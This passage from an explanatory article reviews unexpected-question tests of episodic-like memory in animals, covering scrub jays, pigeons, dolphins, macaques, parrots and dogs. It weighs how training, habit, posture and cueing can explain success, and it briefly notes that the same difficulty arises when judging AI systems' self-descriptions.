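# Unexpected-question tests in animal cognition and their use for AI self-knowledge

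## Why success after training does not show the capacity

An unexpected-question test is a way to study memory in animals, infants and other subjects that cannot describe what they remember. The experimenter lets the subject go through an event that gives it no reason to memorise anything, then asks about a detail of that event, without warning and often only once. Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, took up the method in the early 2000s because an animal can pass many memory tests by learning the test. Rewarding a subject on the test itself, or on close copies of it, is training to the test, and a pass after such training may reflect the training and not the capacity being tested. AI systems raise the same difficulty because they learn from text full of human talk about memory and the self, so a fluent self-description may come from that text alone.

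Psychologists often explain the idea with a question about dinner. Someone unexpectedly asks a friend what the friend ate last night, and the friend thinks back to the evening and says spaghetti. After hearing the same question every morning, the friend comes to expect it and, while eating chicken one evening, makes a mental note to answer "chicken" the next day. That answer will be just as correct as the first, but the friend only has to remember the note, not the meal. This is a planned action, a response that the subject chooses when the event occurs and remembers until the test, so that it need not remember the event itself.

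A person can also answer without thinking back by using general knowledge. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, imagines a student who, when asked about last night's dinner, says "pizza" because yesterday was Monday and Monday is always pizza night. The student is using semantic memory, which holds facts and rules that one can use without recalling when or where one learned them. Episodic memory is memory of a particular event from one's own life, and in humans it usually comes with a sense of reliving the event. People who answer the dinner question from episodic memory often recall more than the food, such as where they sat and what they had been doing beforehand.

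Brain damage can destroy a person's memory for events but leave learned skills intact. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes Clive Wearing, a musician who lost his hippocampus, a brain structure that episodic memory depends on, to a viral infection. Wearing can still converse, play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgets events within seconds. An animal might spend its whole life able to learn but unable to remember events. As Zentall points out, a rat that presses a lever for food may know that pressing brings food without remembering having pressed it before.

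Rats can't report whether they relive past events, so researchers use the term "episodic-like memory" for memory that shows the behavioural signs of episodic memory, without making any claim about conscious experience. Whether conscious recall in animals could ever be shown is a separate dispute. To test for episodic-like memory, researchers need to find behaviour that semantic memory and planned actions would not produce equally well.

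### The scrub-jay experiments

Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson made the classic attempt in 1998 with scrub jays, birds of the crow family that hide food and dig it up later. They gave the jays wax worms, which the birds prefer but which rot, and peanuts, which keep. The review *Time in mind* explains that the birds were hand-raised, so the experimenters could control which of them learned that worms rot.

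On each trial a bird hid either worms or peanuts in one half of a sand-filled tray while a cover blocked the other half. Five days later it hid the other food in the other half, and four hours after that it could search the whole tray, so the worms were either 4 or 124 hours old. One group of birds learned during training that the older worms had rotted. For another group, the experimenters swapped in fresh worms before each training search. On test trials the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds could not find the food by sight or smell. In the first group, 80% of the birds went first to the worm side after 4 hours, and all of them went first to the peanut side after 124 hours. The second group went first to the worm side at both delays, so the first group's switch was not just due to birds forgetting worms faster than peanuts.

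To switch sides, a bird needed to know what it had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago. That matched an early definition by the psychologist Endel Tulving, who in 1972 described episodic memory as storing dated events and their relations in time and space. Davies and Clayton list three criteria that grew out of this work. The memory must contain the what, where and when of an event (content) and hold them together as one representation (structure), and the animal must be able to use it in ways that were not fixed when the memory formed (flexibility). They note that most of the later studies in other species deal only with content.

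Each jay had gone through at least ten practice trials before its first test, so it could have learned a rule to dig left if the worms on the left were recent and right if they were old. Zentall raises a related objection, that the jay may just keep updating its knowledge of which food lies where and whether it is still good, much as a person can know that the milk in the fridge has gone sour without recalling the trip to the shop. In *Replay of incidentally encoded episodic memories in the rat*, Sheridan, Lang and colleagues compare such trained tests to "studying for an upcoming test". Students remember the material but usually forget the evening they spent learning it.

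Defenders of the jay work have a reasonable reply to part of this. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, point out that a jay hiding a worm cannot know how long it will be away, so it has to judge the worm's age when it returns. In the dinner example, this would be like not knowing which answer to prepare. The review *Why might animals remember?* adds that jays revise their searches after finding that a food has decayed at an unexpected rate, which a fixed rule about delays would not predict. Later experiments also provided evidence against familiarity, the sense that something has been met before, or how recently, without recall of the occasion. But this evidence does not fully rule out Zentall's version, because a running record of what is where can include the food's age, and a bird can combine that record with new facts about rotting without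 remembering hiding the food.

The behaviour itself may also be less robust than its fame suggests, though the newer evidence is thin. Worsfold and colleagues repeated the experiment with pine nuts in place of peanuts, a long delay of 76 hours, and four trays, two of which never held food. Only four of their eleven birds finished both tests. All four went first to the worm tray after 4 hours. After 76 hours, one went first to the nut tray, one to the worm tray and two to trays where they had hidden nothing, about what random choice would give. Total searches followed the expected pattern, with more in the nut tray after the long delay, but the interaction between tray and delay was not statistically significant. Worsfold and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence against critics who say that the birds merely forget where the worms are. However, the scattered first searches look rather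 like forgetting, and four birds are too few to decide between the two explanations.

A larger or cleaner jay experiment would still leave a problem with the criterion. Anyone can learn that the Declaration of Independence was signed in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776, and Zentall notes that this is knowledge of what, where and when without episodic memory. One can also vividly remember meeting somebody without knowing where or when it happened. So adding more content to the test does not help much. The friend's first answer differed from the later ones because the friend had no reason to prepare on the first evening.

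This is why researchers test incidental encoding, the storing of a detail that did not matter to what the subject was doing at the time. The subject had no reason to expect a question about the detail when it met it, so it could not plan an answer. Sheridan and colleagues reason that to plan one, an animal would have to know both that the information will matter and what the test will look like.

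### Precedents in infants and adults

Developmental psychologists had already faced the problem of testing memory without language or practice. Meltzoff (1988), in *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay*, showed 14-month-olds six acts with six objects. In the strangest act, an adult bent forward and touched a panel with the forehead, and the panel lit up. The infants watched from a parent's lap and could not practise because the objects were out of reach. A week later they came back and got the objects. Eight of the 12 infants who had seen the head touch copied it or came within about 10 centimetres of doing so. None of the 24 infants in the control groups did, including 12 who had seen the panel light up while the adult's hands rested on its sides and a hidden foot switch controlled the light.

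The infants saw the act in a single session, but they saw it three times in 20 seconds, so this is not quite memory for something seen once. According to *3-4-year-old children's memory flexibility allows adaptation to an altered context*, researchers also still disagree about whether delayed imitation shows episodic memory, though they generally agree that it draws on declarative memory, the broad system that includes both facts and events. An infant might have learned just the fact that this box is a thing one touches with one's head, since facts can be learned from a single experience.

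It is easy to surprise human adults with a memory test. For example, they can judge whether each word on a list is pleasant and then take a memory test that nobody had mentioned. Davies and Clayton report that people seem to use conscious episodic memory in some of the tasks designed for animals but fail others altogether, and that people who do well on one task do not reliably do well on another. If humans can fail these tests, an animal's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capacity.

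### How to build a test

A person can answer an unexpected question in words, but an animal must first learn a reporting response, a trained choice that stands for an answer. Zentall's pigeons learned to peck one colour if they had just pecked and another if they had not, and dogs can learn to repeat their last action on command. The method therefore still requires some training, which is probably its most delicate part. The training should teach the animal what the question means without teaching it to expect the question after the event being tested. Many experimenters handle this by training two tasks separately, then using one as the event and the other as the question.

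The event then has to keep the animal busy with something else. Sheridan and colleagues let rats search a maze for food under lids that were scented on one occasion only. The scents made no difference to finding the food. If the scents had been useful, the rats would have had a reason to store them, and the encoding would not have been incidental.

Experimenters then ask the question on a probe trial, a rare test trial placed among ordinary ones. They often give the probe only once, before any feedback could teach the animal the answer. In most such experiments, the question comes within moments of the event. The review *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* describes this as a common weakness, because a correct answer after such a short gap cannot show that long-term memory is involved.

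Only the first answers are full evidence of the capacity. A friend who was asked a question yesterday may wonder today whether it will come again, and an animal that gets food for a correct reply can start to learn the reply itself. Sheridan and colleagues therefore gave each rat a single critical test at each delay. An animal that guesses between two options will be right half the time, so the evidence has to come from agreement across many animals.

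Finally, the experimenter must rule out other routes to the right answer, and surprise alone does not do this. The student with the Monday pizza would pass an unexpected question, so the answer must not be something the animal could work out from its habits or from general facts. It also should not be something the animal can still sense. Sato (2021), in *Episodic-like memory of rats as retrospective retrieval of incidentally encoded locations*, raises this problem with an earlier experiment that asked rats whether they had just found food. Eating takes time and leaves aftereffects, and a rat might have used those to answer. Sato instead asked rats which of two levers they had just pressed.

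Stimulus generalisation (responding to a new situation as one was trained to respond to a similar one) is harder to exclude. If a rat treats every series of smells as something it will be tested on, the question is unexpected only to the experimenter. The usual check is a control condition in which an animal that generalises would choose differently from one that does not. The strength of this check depends on how closely the control resembles the critical test.

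### Why an animal's own acts are a useful subject

Another advantage of Sato's lever question is that it is about something the rat itself did. Self-knowledge here means accurate information that a subject has about its own acts, memories, dispositions or internal states. Knowing what rats generally do would not tell this rat which lever it pressed a moment ago. The experimenter can check the rat's answer against a record of the press, and few other claims about an animal's self-knowledge are so easy to verify.

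Fugazza, Pongrácz and colleagues (2020), in *Mental representation and episodic-like memory of own actions in dogs*, argue that memory of one's own actions is a building block of the more complex ability of self-representation. They consider it a better way to study self-representation in dogs than the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own image. A dog living among people gains little from knowing the colour of its fur and plausibly more from keeping track of what it has just done.

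A building block is much less than self-consciousness, though. A rat could remember that the left lever went down without any thought that it had pressed the lever itself. Fugazza and colleagues do not take their results to show a full concept of self, or autonoetic consciousness, the awareness of oneself as having lived through the remembered event. *Thinking chickens*, a review of cognition in chickens and other birds, goes further and describes pigeons that could report their own recent behaviour as having knowledge about their own knowledge, which seems too strong. A pigeon that picks the right colour after pecking has reported an act. To show knowledge about its knowledge, it would have to answer a different question about the memory itself, such as whether it remembers what it did at all.

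## Teaching pigeons to answer a question about what they just did

Zentall compares teaching a pigeon a reporting response to giving it a rudimentary language. The language has one question and two possible answers. He and three colleagues at the University of Kentucky published the experiment that began this work in 2001. The question was roughly "did you just peck?", and the bird answered by pecking a red or a green light.

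### How two colours come to ask a question

The Kentucky team used eight pigeons, retired breeding birds that had been in an unrelated experiment. Each bird worked alone in a box with a grain feeder and a row of three keys, small panels that light up and register pecks.

Every training trial began with white lines on the middle key. When the lines were vertical, the bird had to peck them, and its first peck after four seconds turned them off. When they were horizontal, it had to avoid pecking for four seconds. The two side keys then lit up, one red and one green, with the sides chosen at random on each trial. The bird got grain for choosing red after pecking vertical lines, or green after not pecking horizontal ones. The colours were reversed for four of the birds, so a general preference for red could not produce the result.

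Each bird trained in sessions of 96 trials until, in two consecutive sessions, it directed at least 90% of its pecks at the lines to the vertical ones and chose the correct colour on at least 90% of trials. This took a little over nine sessions on average, and each bird then had five more.

High scores don't establish that a bird knows red means "I pecked", because vertical lines and pecking always came together. The bird could have learned that red goes with vertical lines and paid no attention to what it had done. It might even have settled on red as soon as the lines appeared, which would make the choice a planned action.

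Pigeons seem to plan in this way at times. Zentall (2010), in *Coding of stimuli by animals*, reviews attempts to find out what a pigeon remembers between a first stimulus and a later choice. The usual method is to vary the stimuli and see what makes accuracy fall faster as the delay grows. In one experiment, pigeons forgot lines faster than colours, whether they later had to choose between lines or between colours made little difference, and so they were apparently remembering the first stimulus. In another, pigeons that had seen lines forgot more slowly when only one pair of choices could follow than when either of two pairs could, which would make sense if they were remembering the choice they meant to make. The Kentucky birds also saw lines first, so they may well have been planning too.

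High scores in training therefore can't show that a bird remembers pecking, but they make it possible to test for that memory. The test is to have the colours appear after something other than lines. A bird that has learned a question about lines should then choose at random, while a bird that has learned a question about pecking can still answer. A failure would be hard to interpret, since a bird might remember its peck but have learned the wrong question.

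### The surprise choice

Next, the team needed the birds to peck without being required to. If a light regularly comes on before food, a pigeon will usually start pecking the light, even though pecking doesn't affect the food. So in the second phase, a yellow light came on for four seconds and food followed, whatever the bird did. A blue light also came on for four seconds, but no food followed. The birds pecked the yellow light and mostly ignored the blue one. By the end of this phase, an average bird had seen each light nearly 500 times, and a red/green choice had never followed either one. After each session, the birds did 24 of the old line trials so they would not forget how to answer.

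The red and green keys then lit up after the yellow or blue light for the first time. Until then, the bird had never needed to remember pecking at yellow. If it could remember anyway, it should choose the colour for pecking after yellow and the other colour after blue.

The test was one session of 96 trials, and the birds could still earn food. The four birds in the consistent group earned it by choosing the colour that matched what they had just done, and the four in the inconsistent group by choosing the colour that did not match. The consistent group chose the rewarded colour on 71.4% of trials and the inconsistent group on 39.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The inconsistent group therefore chose the matching colour about 60% of the time, even though it earned them no food. If the birds had just been learning a new task from scratch, both groups should have ended up above 50%.

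So the birds carried something over from the line training. But figures for the whole session are poor evidence about unexpected questions. The first red/green choice after a yellow light is unexpected, but by the tenth the bird can prepare its answer while it is still pecking, or learn which colour brings food after yellow. The results show signs of learning from the food. Without it, the two groups should have matched colour to behaviour about equally often, but the consistent group did so on 71% of trials and the inconsistent group on 60%. The food probably caused this gap, although with four birds in each group it could also be due to chance.

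For this reason the team also looked at each bird's first four trials, one for each combination of light (yellow or blue) and position of the red key (left or right). They ignored which colour was rewarded and counted only whether the choice matched the bird's pecking. It matched on 22 of 32 choices (68.8%), and this is the figure to take seriously. However, three of the four trials came after the bird had already faced the surprise test, and the team did not report the first trial separately.

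### Memory or habit

Some of these pigeons may have answered from general knowledge, like the student who says "pizza" because yesterday was Monday. A bird that has pecked yellow lights for ten sessions could answer from knowing that it pecks yellow lights, rather than from remembering what it just did. The team raised a version of this objection, noting that the food had encouraged the birds to peck yellow.

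To address this, the researchers tested the same birds with something new. After more practice with the lines, each bird had four test trials. On two of them a white circle appeared on the middle key, and on the other two the key stayed dark for four seconds. Nobody had taught the birds to peck circles, but they pecked them about 3.3 times a trial and hardly ever pecked the dark key. Their colour choices matched their behaviour 23 times out of 32 (71.9%).

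The birds had no history with the circle, so they could not have answered from a habit of pecking it. But the question was less of a surprise this time. The birds had completed a whole session in which the colours followed lights other than the lines, and had then gone back to line trials, which always ended in a red/green choice. When a circle lit up on the same key, they had good reason to expect the choice again. Stimulus generalisation may also have contributed. The circle was white on black like the lines, and a bird that took it for another version of the vertical lines would both peck it and choose the colour for pecking.

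A better way to separate memory from habit is to break the habit on the test trial. If a bird for once ignored the yellow light, habit and memory would lead it to choose different colours. The Kentucky birds rarely ignored it, and the team did not report which colours they chose on those trials. Older research does include such trials. Maki (1979) studied whether pigeons remember food, or its absence, better when either is a surprise. Earlier research had suggested that animals remember surprising events better, but nearly all of it had used electric shocks.

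Zentall's review describes one of Maki's experiments from that year as an unexpected-question test, although the experiment came almost two decades before the term "episodic-like memory" appeared. The pigeons first learned to choose red if they had just received food and green if they had not. In a separate task, they learned that pecking vertical lines brought food and pecking horizontal lines did not. On probe trials, the red and green lights came on right after the lines and their usual outcome. The birds chose correctly over 66% of the time.

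The pigeons could have done this from habit, because vertical lines had always meant food. But on other probes Maki reversed the outcomes, so that food followed the horizontal lines and nothing followed the vertical ones. A bird relying on habit would tend to get these probes wrong, but the pigeons were right over 80% of the time. This suggests that they were answering from what had just happened rather than from what usually happened.

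Zentall suggests that accuracy rose because the surprising outcome was easier to remember. That is plausible, but it makes the reversed trials less like the dinner question, since a bird may store an event simply because it is startling. Food also matters to a hungry pigeon, whether or not it is surprising. Maki's reversed trials are therefore good evidence against habit, but weaker evidence that pigeons store details that don't matter to them.

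### Answering from posture

In all of these experiments the pigeon chose within moments of the event, so it could have relied on its current bodily state, a simpler explanation than memory. Unlike a pigeon that has stood still, one that has just pecked for four seconds has been working its neck muscles, has its head close to the key, and may still be inclined to peck. During the line training, the bird was rewarded for choosing the colour for pecking while in this state, so it could have learned to choose by its posture or its lingering tendency to peck. Maki's birds could have used a similar cue, since a pigeon that has just eaten may still have its head near the feeder.

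Some evidence suggests that pigeons use their own behaviour to bridge a delay. In *Short-Term Remembering of Discriminative Stimuli in Pigeons*, birds saw a red or green light and then waited up to six seconds before they could respond to it. On half the trials, the feeder operated during the wait to interrupt whatever the birds were doing. In a later condition, they could peck while they waited. Accuracy was lowest after the feeder had operated and highest when the birds could peck. The birds may have been holding the answer in their movements, as a person holds up three fingers to keep count, but the feeder could also have disturbed some inner form of rehearsal. The 2001 experiment had almost no delay, so any leftover bodily state would have been at its strongest.

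A bird that can tell from its own posture whether it has been pecking still has accurate information about itself. That is self-knowledge by a modest standard, though it isn't memory.

Crystal (2009), in *Elements of episodic-like memory in animal models*, credits Singer and Zentall with identifying the problem and says they tried to avoid it in 2007 by changing the question to "where did you just peck?" Both answers now follow a peck, so the bodily effects of having pecked should be the same for each.

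The birds first learned to report which side they had just pecked. A white light came on at the left or right key, and the bird pecked it. Then a triangle appeared on the middle key. Pecking it brought the bird's beak to the same place before every answer and turned on the red and green lights. Red was correct if the bird had first pecked left, and green if it had first pecked right. The two colours changed sides from trial to trial, so the bird could not succeed by going back to the side it had come from.

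In a separate task, the bird got food for choosing vertical lines after a yellow light and horizontal lines after a blue light. The correct lines could be on either side, so the bird had to attend to their direction, and the side it pecked was incidental. On probe trials, the triangle appeared after the bird had chosen its lines, followed by the red and green lights. On over 71% of these trials, the pigeons picked the colour for the side they had pecked.

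This is the most convincing of the pigeon experiments. A lingering tendency to peck cannot explain the result, and neither can habit, because the side varied at random. Posture is harder to rule out. Crystal says the middle peck makes it less likely that the birds used beak position as a cue, which seems about right. But a pigeon that comes to the centre from the left may still have its feet or weight slightly to the left, and less than two seconds passed between the peck and the question. Making the bird walk to the back of the box before answering would be a stronger check.

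The triangle also caused a new difficulty. In training, the birds had seen it only just before the red/green question, so on a probe trial it signalled that the question was coming. Because this signal came after the peck, it could not have led the bird to store the side, but it could have prompted the bird to turn a fading memory into an answer before the colours appeared.

Zentall, Singer and Stagner removed this cue in 2008. Each ordinary trial of the line task now ended with a peck at an orange light on the middle key, followed by food. On probe trials, the red and green lights followed the orange light instead of food. Nothing distinguished a probe from an ordinary trial until the colours appeared. The birds now chose correctly more than 62% of the time.

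The drop from 71% fits the idea that the triangle had been helping, but the comparison is weak because the scores come from separate experiments with different procedures. Pigeons can apparently answer a question of this kind, but most of the time they don't remember the answer. A bird that guesses whenever it doesn't remember will still be right half of those times. On that assumption, 62% correct means that the birds remembered the side on about one probe in four, and 71% means about two in five.

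### Unpredictable questions

In 2006, Skov-Rackette, Miller and Shettleworth in Toronto tried another way to stop pigeons from preparing an answer. In *What–Where–When Memory in Pigeons*, they tested six birds that always knew a question was coming but not which one.

On each trial a red disk or a green triangle appeared at one of eight places around the edge of a touch screen. It vanished, and after either two or six seconds the bird got one of three tests. In the "what" test it chose between the disk and the triangle. In the "where" test it chose between two grey squares, one of which was in the shape's old position. In the "when" test it had to peck a blue paw if the wait had been short and a yellow sunburst if it had been long. The birds learned the three tests in separate sessions. The experimenters then mixed the tests in shorter and shorter blocks, until the test on one trial no longer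 predicted the test on the next.

The birds eventually got more than 80% correct on each test. A bird that stored only one of the three features on each trial, and guessed at the others, would average about 67%, so these birds must often have stored more than one. Skov-Rackette and her co-authors conclude that the birds stored all three on at least 52% of trials. They multiplied the three success rates together, which counts lucky guesses as memories. After correcting for guessing, 80% correct on each test would mean the birds stored all three features on only about a fifth of trials. The true figure is probably higher, because the birds later averaged 87% or more on the first test of a trial.

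These questions were expected, even though it was unpredictable which one would come. If the friend from the dinner example knows that somebody will ask every morning about the food, the seat or the time of the meal, the friend can memorize all three at the table. The pigeons in the 2007 experiment had no reason to prepare when they chose their lines, because until the first probe nobody had asked them about the side in that task.

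Zentall argues that a pigeon need not have foresight to expect a question. After many repetitions of the same question, the bird may simply have formed an association that the question brings back.

The Toronto birds had many repetitions. When the experimenters first mixed the tests, accuracy on the "when" test fell sharply, while accuracy on the other two hardly changed. One bird spent 51 sessions on the first stage of mixing, and four of the six moved on only because the experimenters lowered the pass mark. Memory that takes this much training to produce is very different from incidental encoding.

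The experiment is a good test of whether the what, where and when form a single memory, the "structure" criterion that scrub-jay researchers had proposed. On occasional trials the birds got two different tests in a row. With the longer viewing time, they were right on 87.4% of the first tests and 79.5% of the second. If the features sat in separate memories, a bird should have been right on both tests 69.5% of the time, the product of the two scores. The actual figure was 69.4%, so getting the first answer right made a bird no more likely to get the second one right.

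Crystal takes this to show that an animal can store several features of an event without remembering the event as a whole. Crystal may be right, but training could have encouraged the birds to store the features separately, since they had learned the three tests separately. Skov-Rackette and colleagues had the same concern, so they ran a second experiment in which any link between a shape and its position should have helped the birds from the start of training. They again found no sign of a link. None of the Kentucky experiments included two questions about the same event, so it remains unclear whether a pigeon that reports which side it pecked remembers anything else about that moment.

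The second of the two tests in Toronto was at first close to an unexpected question. Until then, every trial had ended after a single test, and the end of a trial is normally a cue for a pigeon to forget what it has just seen. The second test must have surprised the birds the first time it appeared. But they went on to get 24 of these double tests in every session, and the 79.5% is an average over all of them.

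## Making the question unexpected for dogs

An animal that answers by repeating an action is much less likely to be right by luck than a pigeon choosing between two colours, because it could do many other things instead. In *Memory for recent actions in the bottlenosed dolphin (tursiops truncatus)*, Mercado, Murray and colleagues (1998) taught two dolphins a hand gesture that meant roughly "repeat what you just did". Both dolphins could then repeat behaviours that nobody had taught them to repeat, and one of them repeated all 36 behaviours the researchers tried with her.

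Trainers usually ask for each behaviour with its own gesture, so a dolphin might remember the gesture rather than what it did. *Cued repetition of self-directed behaviors in macaques* (Paukner, Anderson and colleagues) describes how the dolphin researchers checked this. Sometimes they gave the "repeat" gesture twice in a row, so the last gesture before the second repetition did not specify a behaviour. At other times they let the dolphin choose what to do, without a gesture. One of the two dolphins succeeded at both. *Memory for action events in the bottlenosed dolphin* (Mercado, Uyeyama and Pack, 1999) later concluded that dolphins remember objects and places as well as their own movements.

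The dolphins still had good reason to expect the question. After so much practice, a dolphin could plan ahead by keeping its last movement ready in case the repeat gesture came, even if it had chosen the movement itself. Fugazza and colleagues raise this problem in their 2020 paper on dogs, which was partly an attempt to address it.

With less practice, the animal may not learn the question at all. Paukner and her co-authors trained two pigtailed macaques to repeat just two behaviours each, such as scratching and grooming, which took one monkey 55 sessions and the other 113. When the experimenters asked them to repeat something new (a yawn for one monkey, a coo for the other), neither did. One scratched on 12 of 22 trials and the other on 29 of 30. They had probably learned something like "scratch if you just scratched", which can't be used to ask about anything else.

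Parrots did better with almost as little training. In *Memory for own actions in parrots*, Torres Ortiz, Smeele and colleagues (2022) taught three blue-throated macaws to repeat four behaviours, then asked them to repeat three new ones. Each bird succeeded with two of the three. Torres Ortiz and colleagues argue that this request was unexpected because the birds had never had to repeat the new behaviours and had gone about 45 days without a repeat test. But the birds were still performing on command for a trainer who had often followed a command with "repeat". The dog researchers classed a nearly identical test as one the animal might have expected, which seems the safer view.

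### Replacing one expectation with another

In 2016, Claudia Fugazza, Ákos Pogány and Ádám Miklósi of Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest tried a different approach, giving dogs something else to expect. They tested 17 pet dogs whose owners had trained them with a method called "Do as I Do". The owner demonstrates an act and says "Do it!", and the dog earns a reward by copying the act as closely as its body allows. For example, if the owner taps an umbrella with a hand, the dog should tap it with a paw.

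The training used six acts with three objects (a bucket, an umbrella and a chair), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Dogs May Possess a Type of Memory Once Considered 'Uniquely Human'*. The owners first gave an ordinary copying test, which the dogs had reason to expect. Sixteen of the 17 dogs passed, as dvm360's *Can Dogs Recall Human Actions?* (2016) reports.

The owners then kept demonstrating the acts but stopped asking the dogs to copy them. Instead, the dogs had to lie down on a blue carpet after every demonstration, whatever the act. This training continued until they lay down without waiting for a command. The dogs no longer needed to know which act they had seen, because the right response was always the same.

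KNAU's *Your Dog Remembers Every Move You Make* (2016) describes one test trial. A man walks to an open umbrella and taps it while his dog watches. The dog spends a minute behind a partition, where it can't see the umbrella, then returns to its mat and lies down. The man says "Do it!", and the dog trots over to the umbrella and taps it with a paw.

Brulliard (2016) reports in *Pet dogs seem to watch, recall* that about 60% of the dogs copied the act after one minute and about 35% after one hour. The one-hour figure comes to six dogs. The one-minute figure would be ten, although dvm360 gives it as 11.

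### Checking that the dogs were surprised

The dogs' habit of lying down without a command suggests they had come to expect the command to lie down rather than "Do it!". The Budapest team also measured how long the dogs looked at their owners, because dogs tend to look longer at unexpected things. According to Scientific American's *Your Dog Remembers Even More about What You Do Than You Think*, the dogs looked longer after the surprise "Do it!" than they had before.

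The team was right to check this, since many experimenters assume that a question is unexpected. But a long look could also mean that the dog needs time to work out what to do. It has just settled into one habit and now has to go back to an older one, which might slow it down whether or not it is surprised.

A more basic limitation is that both checks test what the dog expected to happen next, not why it stored the demonstration. A dog could be fairly sure it will have to lie down and still keep the umbrella in mind in case the owner says "Do it!" after all.

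### Comparing expected and unexpected tests

Comparing the results with those of an expected test can also show whether the surprise made a difference. The same team had already run an expected test with longer delays. In *Do as I … Did! Long-term memory of imitative actions in dogs*, Fugazza, Pogány and Miklosi (2015) tested 24 dogs that had learned to copy on command. Half copied straight after the demonstration. The other half waited 1, 2, 12 or 24 hours, and during the two longest delays they went home with their owners and did what they normally did.

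The design also checked that the dogs were copying. The experimenters chose two possible acts for each of four objects, but each dog saw only one of the two. For example, the owner either walked around a motorcycle helmet or touched it with a hand. A dog that was merely attracted to the helmet because its owner had just used it might do either. The dogs performed one of the two acts in 76 of 95 tests, and in 74 of those 76 it was the act they had seen. The person who scored the videos did not know what the owners had demonstrated.

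Overall, the dogs copied correctly about 78% of the time, and waiting made little difference. Dogs that expect to copy an act can remember it for a day, but only six of the 17 dogs in the surprise test remembered it for an hour. Fugazza told Brulliard that the low score in the surprise test suggests episodic-like memory, since episodic memory in humans also fades faster than other kinds.

The comparison suggests that expecting a test changes what a dog remembers, but it provides little evidence about what kind of memory the surprised dogs used. Dogs probably forget both facts and events sooner when they have no reason to remember them. The results after one minute and one hour also differ by only four or five dogs, and the two experiments used different dogs and objects.

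The retraining could also account for part of the gap. A dog that has recently earned many treats by lying down might stay on the carpet even if it remembers the umbrella. But this should lower the scores at both delays, so it doesn't explain why the dogs did worse after an hour.

Alexandra Horowitz, who runs a dog cognition laboratory at Barnard College, told Brulliard that the failures puzzled her. More than a third of the dogs did not copy the act even after a minute, and she would not expect only some dogs to have episodic-like memory. This isn't a very strong objection, because people have episodic memory and still forget most of what they see, especially when it doesn't matter to them. If every dog had succeeded, one might suspect that they had been preparing for the test.

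### The effect of earlier training

Clive Wynne, who studies dogs at Arizona State University, had a more serious concern. He thought long experience of "Do it!" might have taught the dogs to always pay some attention to what people do, in case they had to copy it. Crystal, whose review of the pigeon experiments came up earlier, raised a similar objection in 2016. According to Fugazza and colleagues, he accepted that the test was unexpected but doubted that the dogs had encoded the actions incidentally, because copying tests had reliably followed demonstrations earlier in their training.

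If a teacher gives a quiz after every lesson for a year and then stops, the students may soon stop expecting quizzes, but some will keep taking notes out of habit. A quiz a month later will surprise those students, but they will still do well, and their success will show very little about what students remember when they aren't trying.

More retraining would weaken this objection but could not remove it. To answer the question, the dogs must still know that "Do it!" means "copy what you saw", so a demonstration remains something they may one day have to copy. Removing the objection would require asking about an event that has never come before a test, and a demonstration by the owner can't be such an event for a dog trained this way.

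### Asking dogs about their everyday acts

The 2020 experiment therefore tested dogs on things they did on their own at home. Ten dogs first learned to repeat their own acts. The owner would say "Jump!", for example, and then "Repeat!", and the dog had to jump again. The dogs practised with six acts, and by the end they repeated these correctly about 84% of the time. They were right 73% of the time with other acts they knew but had never had to repeat. In one test, the dogs had to repeat doing nothing. The owner told the dog to stay, waited five seconds and said "Repeat!", and nine of the ten dogs stayed put for at least another five seconds.

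All of this still looked like training, so the dogs could have prepared for it. For the unexpected test, the owner sat on a sofa or bench and read a book or typed on a phone, apparently ignoring the dog. When the dog did something easy to identify, such as drinking from its bowl or lying down, the owner called it over and said "Repeat!". In another version, the dog could explore four unfamiliar objects, including a plush toy and a doll, and the owner waited for it to do something with one of them.

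The owners also tried both versions with longer delays, during which the dog was away from the place where it had acted. For the hour-long delay, the dog stayed in its crate so it wouldn't do anything else that might count as an answer. Each dog had one trial of each version at each delay.

| Time between the act and "Repeat!" | Everyday acts | Acts with new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 seconds | 7 of 10 dogs | 7 of 10 dogs |
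| 20 seconds | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 1 minute | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 hour | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

This is a good answer to Crystal. A dog drinks and lies down many times a day without anyone asking it to repeat the action, so it would have to memorise nearly everything it did to be ready for the request. The version with new objects is less convincing, because four strange things on the floor might well remind a trained dog of a training session.

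The surprise must still have worn off a little, because each dog went through eight of these trials, in random order. The results are sorted by delay, so they combine dogs' early and late trials. Scores from the first trial alone would have been more useful. Still, eight requests spread among all the things a dog does at home gave the dogs much less reason to prepare than the regular demonstrations of 2016.

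A second laboratory has taught dogs to answer the same kind of question. *Do That Again! Memory for Self-Performed Actions in Dogs (Canis familiaris)* (2022) reports that dogs learned to repeat their acts on cue, including untrained acts they had made up on request. According to *Study* (2022), a University at Buffalo press release, there were only three dogs, and the team that taught them the cue "again" included Eduardo Mercado, who had led the dolphin experiments. These results make it more believable that dogs can learn a general command to repeat, but they don't add to the evidence on surprise, since nobody led these dogs to expect something else.

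### What the controls rule out

Dogs are very good at reading people, so an owner who knows the answer might give it away with a glance. To test this, a second person silently gestured for the dog to do something while the owner faced away with eyes closed and ears covered, singing loudly. The owner then turned to the dog and said "Repeat!" without knowing what it had done. All ten dogs repeated the right act.

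So dogs can answer this question without help. But in this control the dog had acted on command and could have expected the question. In the surprise trials the owner had watched the dog, or at least knew what it had done, and the only protection against cues was telling the owner to look straight ahead. A better design would have had someone who had been out of the room give the command in those trials too.

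A dog that has just drunk from its bowl might drink again even if no one says "Repeat!". So the researchers ran trials in which the owner called the dog over after a spontaneous act and then let it go. None of the ten dogs repeated the act in the next 30 seconds, in either the everyday version or the one with new objects. In other trials the owner said a word that meant nothing to the dog, such as "Blue" or "Farfalla", and again no dog repeated its act.

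These controls came right after the act, so they work well for the short delays, but the hour-long delay needed its own control. A dog that has spent an hour in a crate may be thirsty, so it might head for the water bowl whatever its owner says. A dog that likes the plush toy best may lose interest after playing with it and then pick it again an hour later. Only three or four dogs succeeded after an hour, so a few such coincidences would be enough to explain the result. The evidence for memory in this experiment is therefore much stronger at 20 seconds than at an hour.

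Even a 20-second delay is an improvement on the pigeon experiments, in which the bird answered within moments and could have relied on its posture. The dogs walked away and came back before they answered, so they are unlikely to have relied on posture.

### Recall or priming

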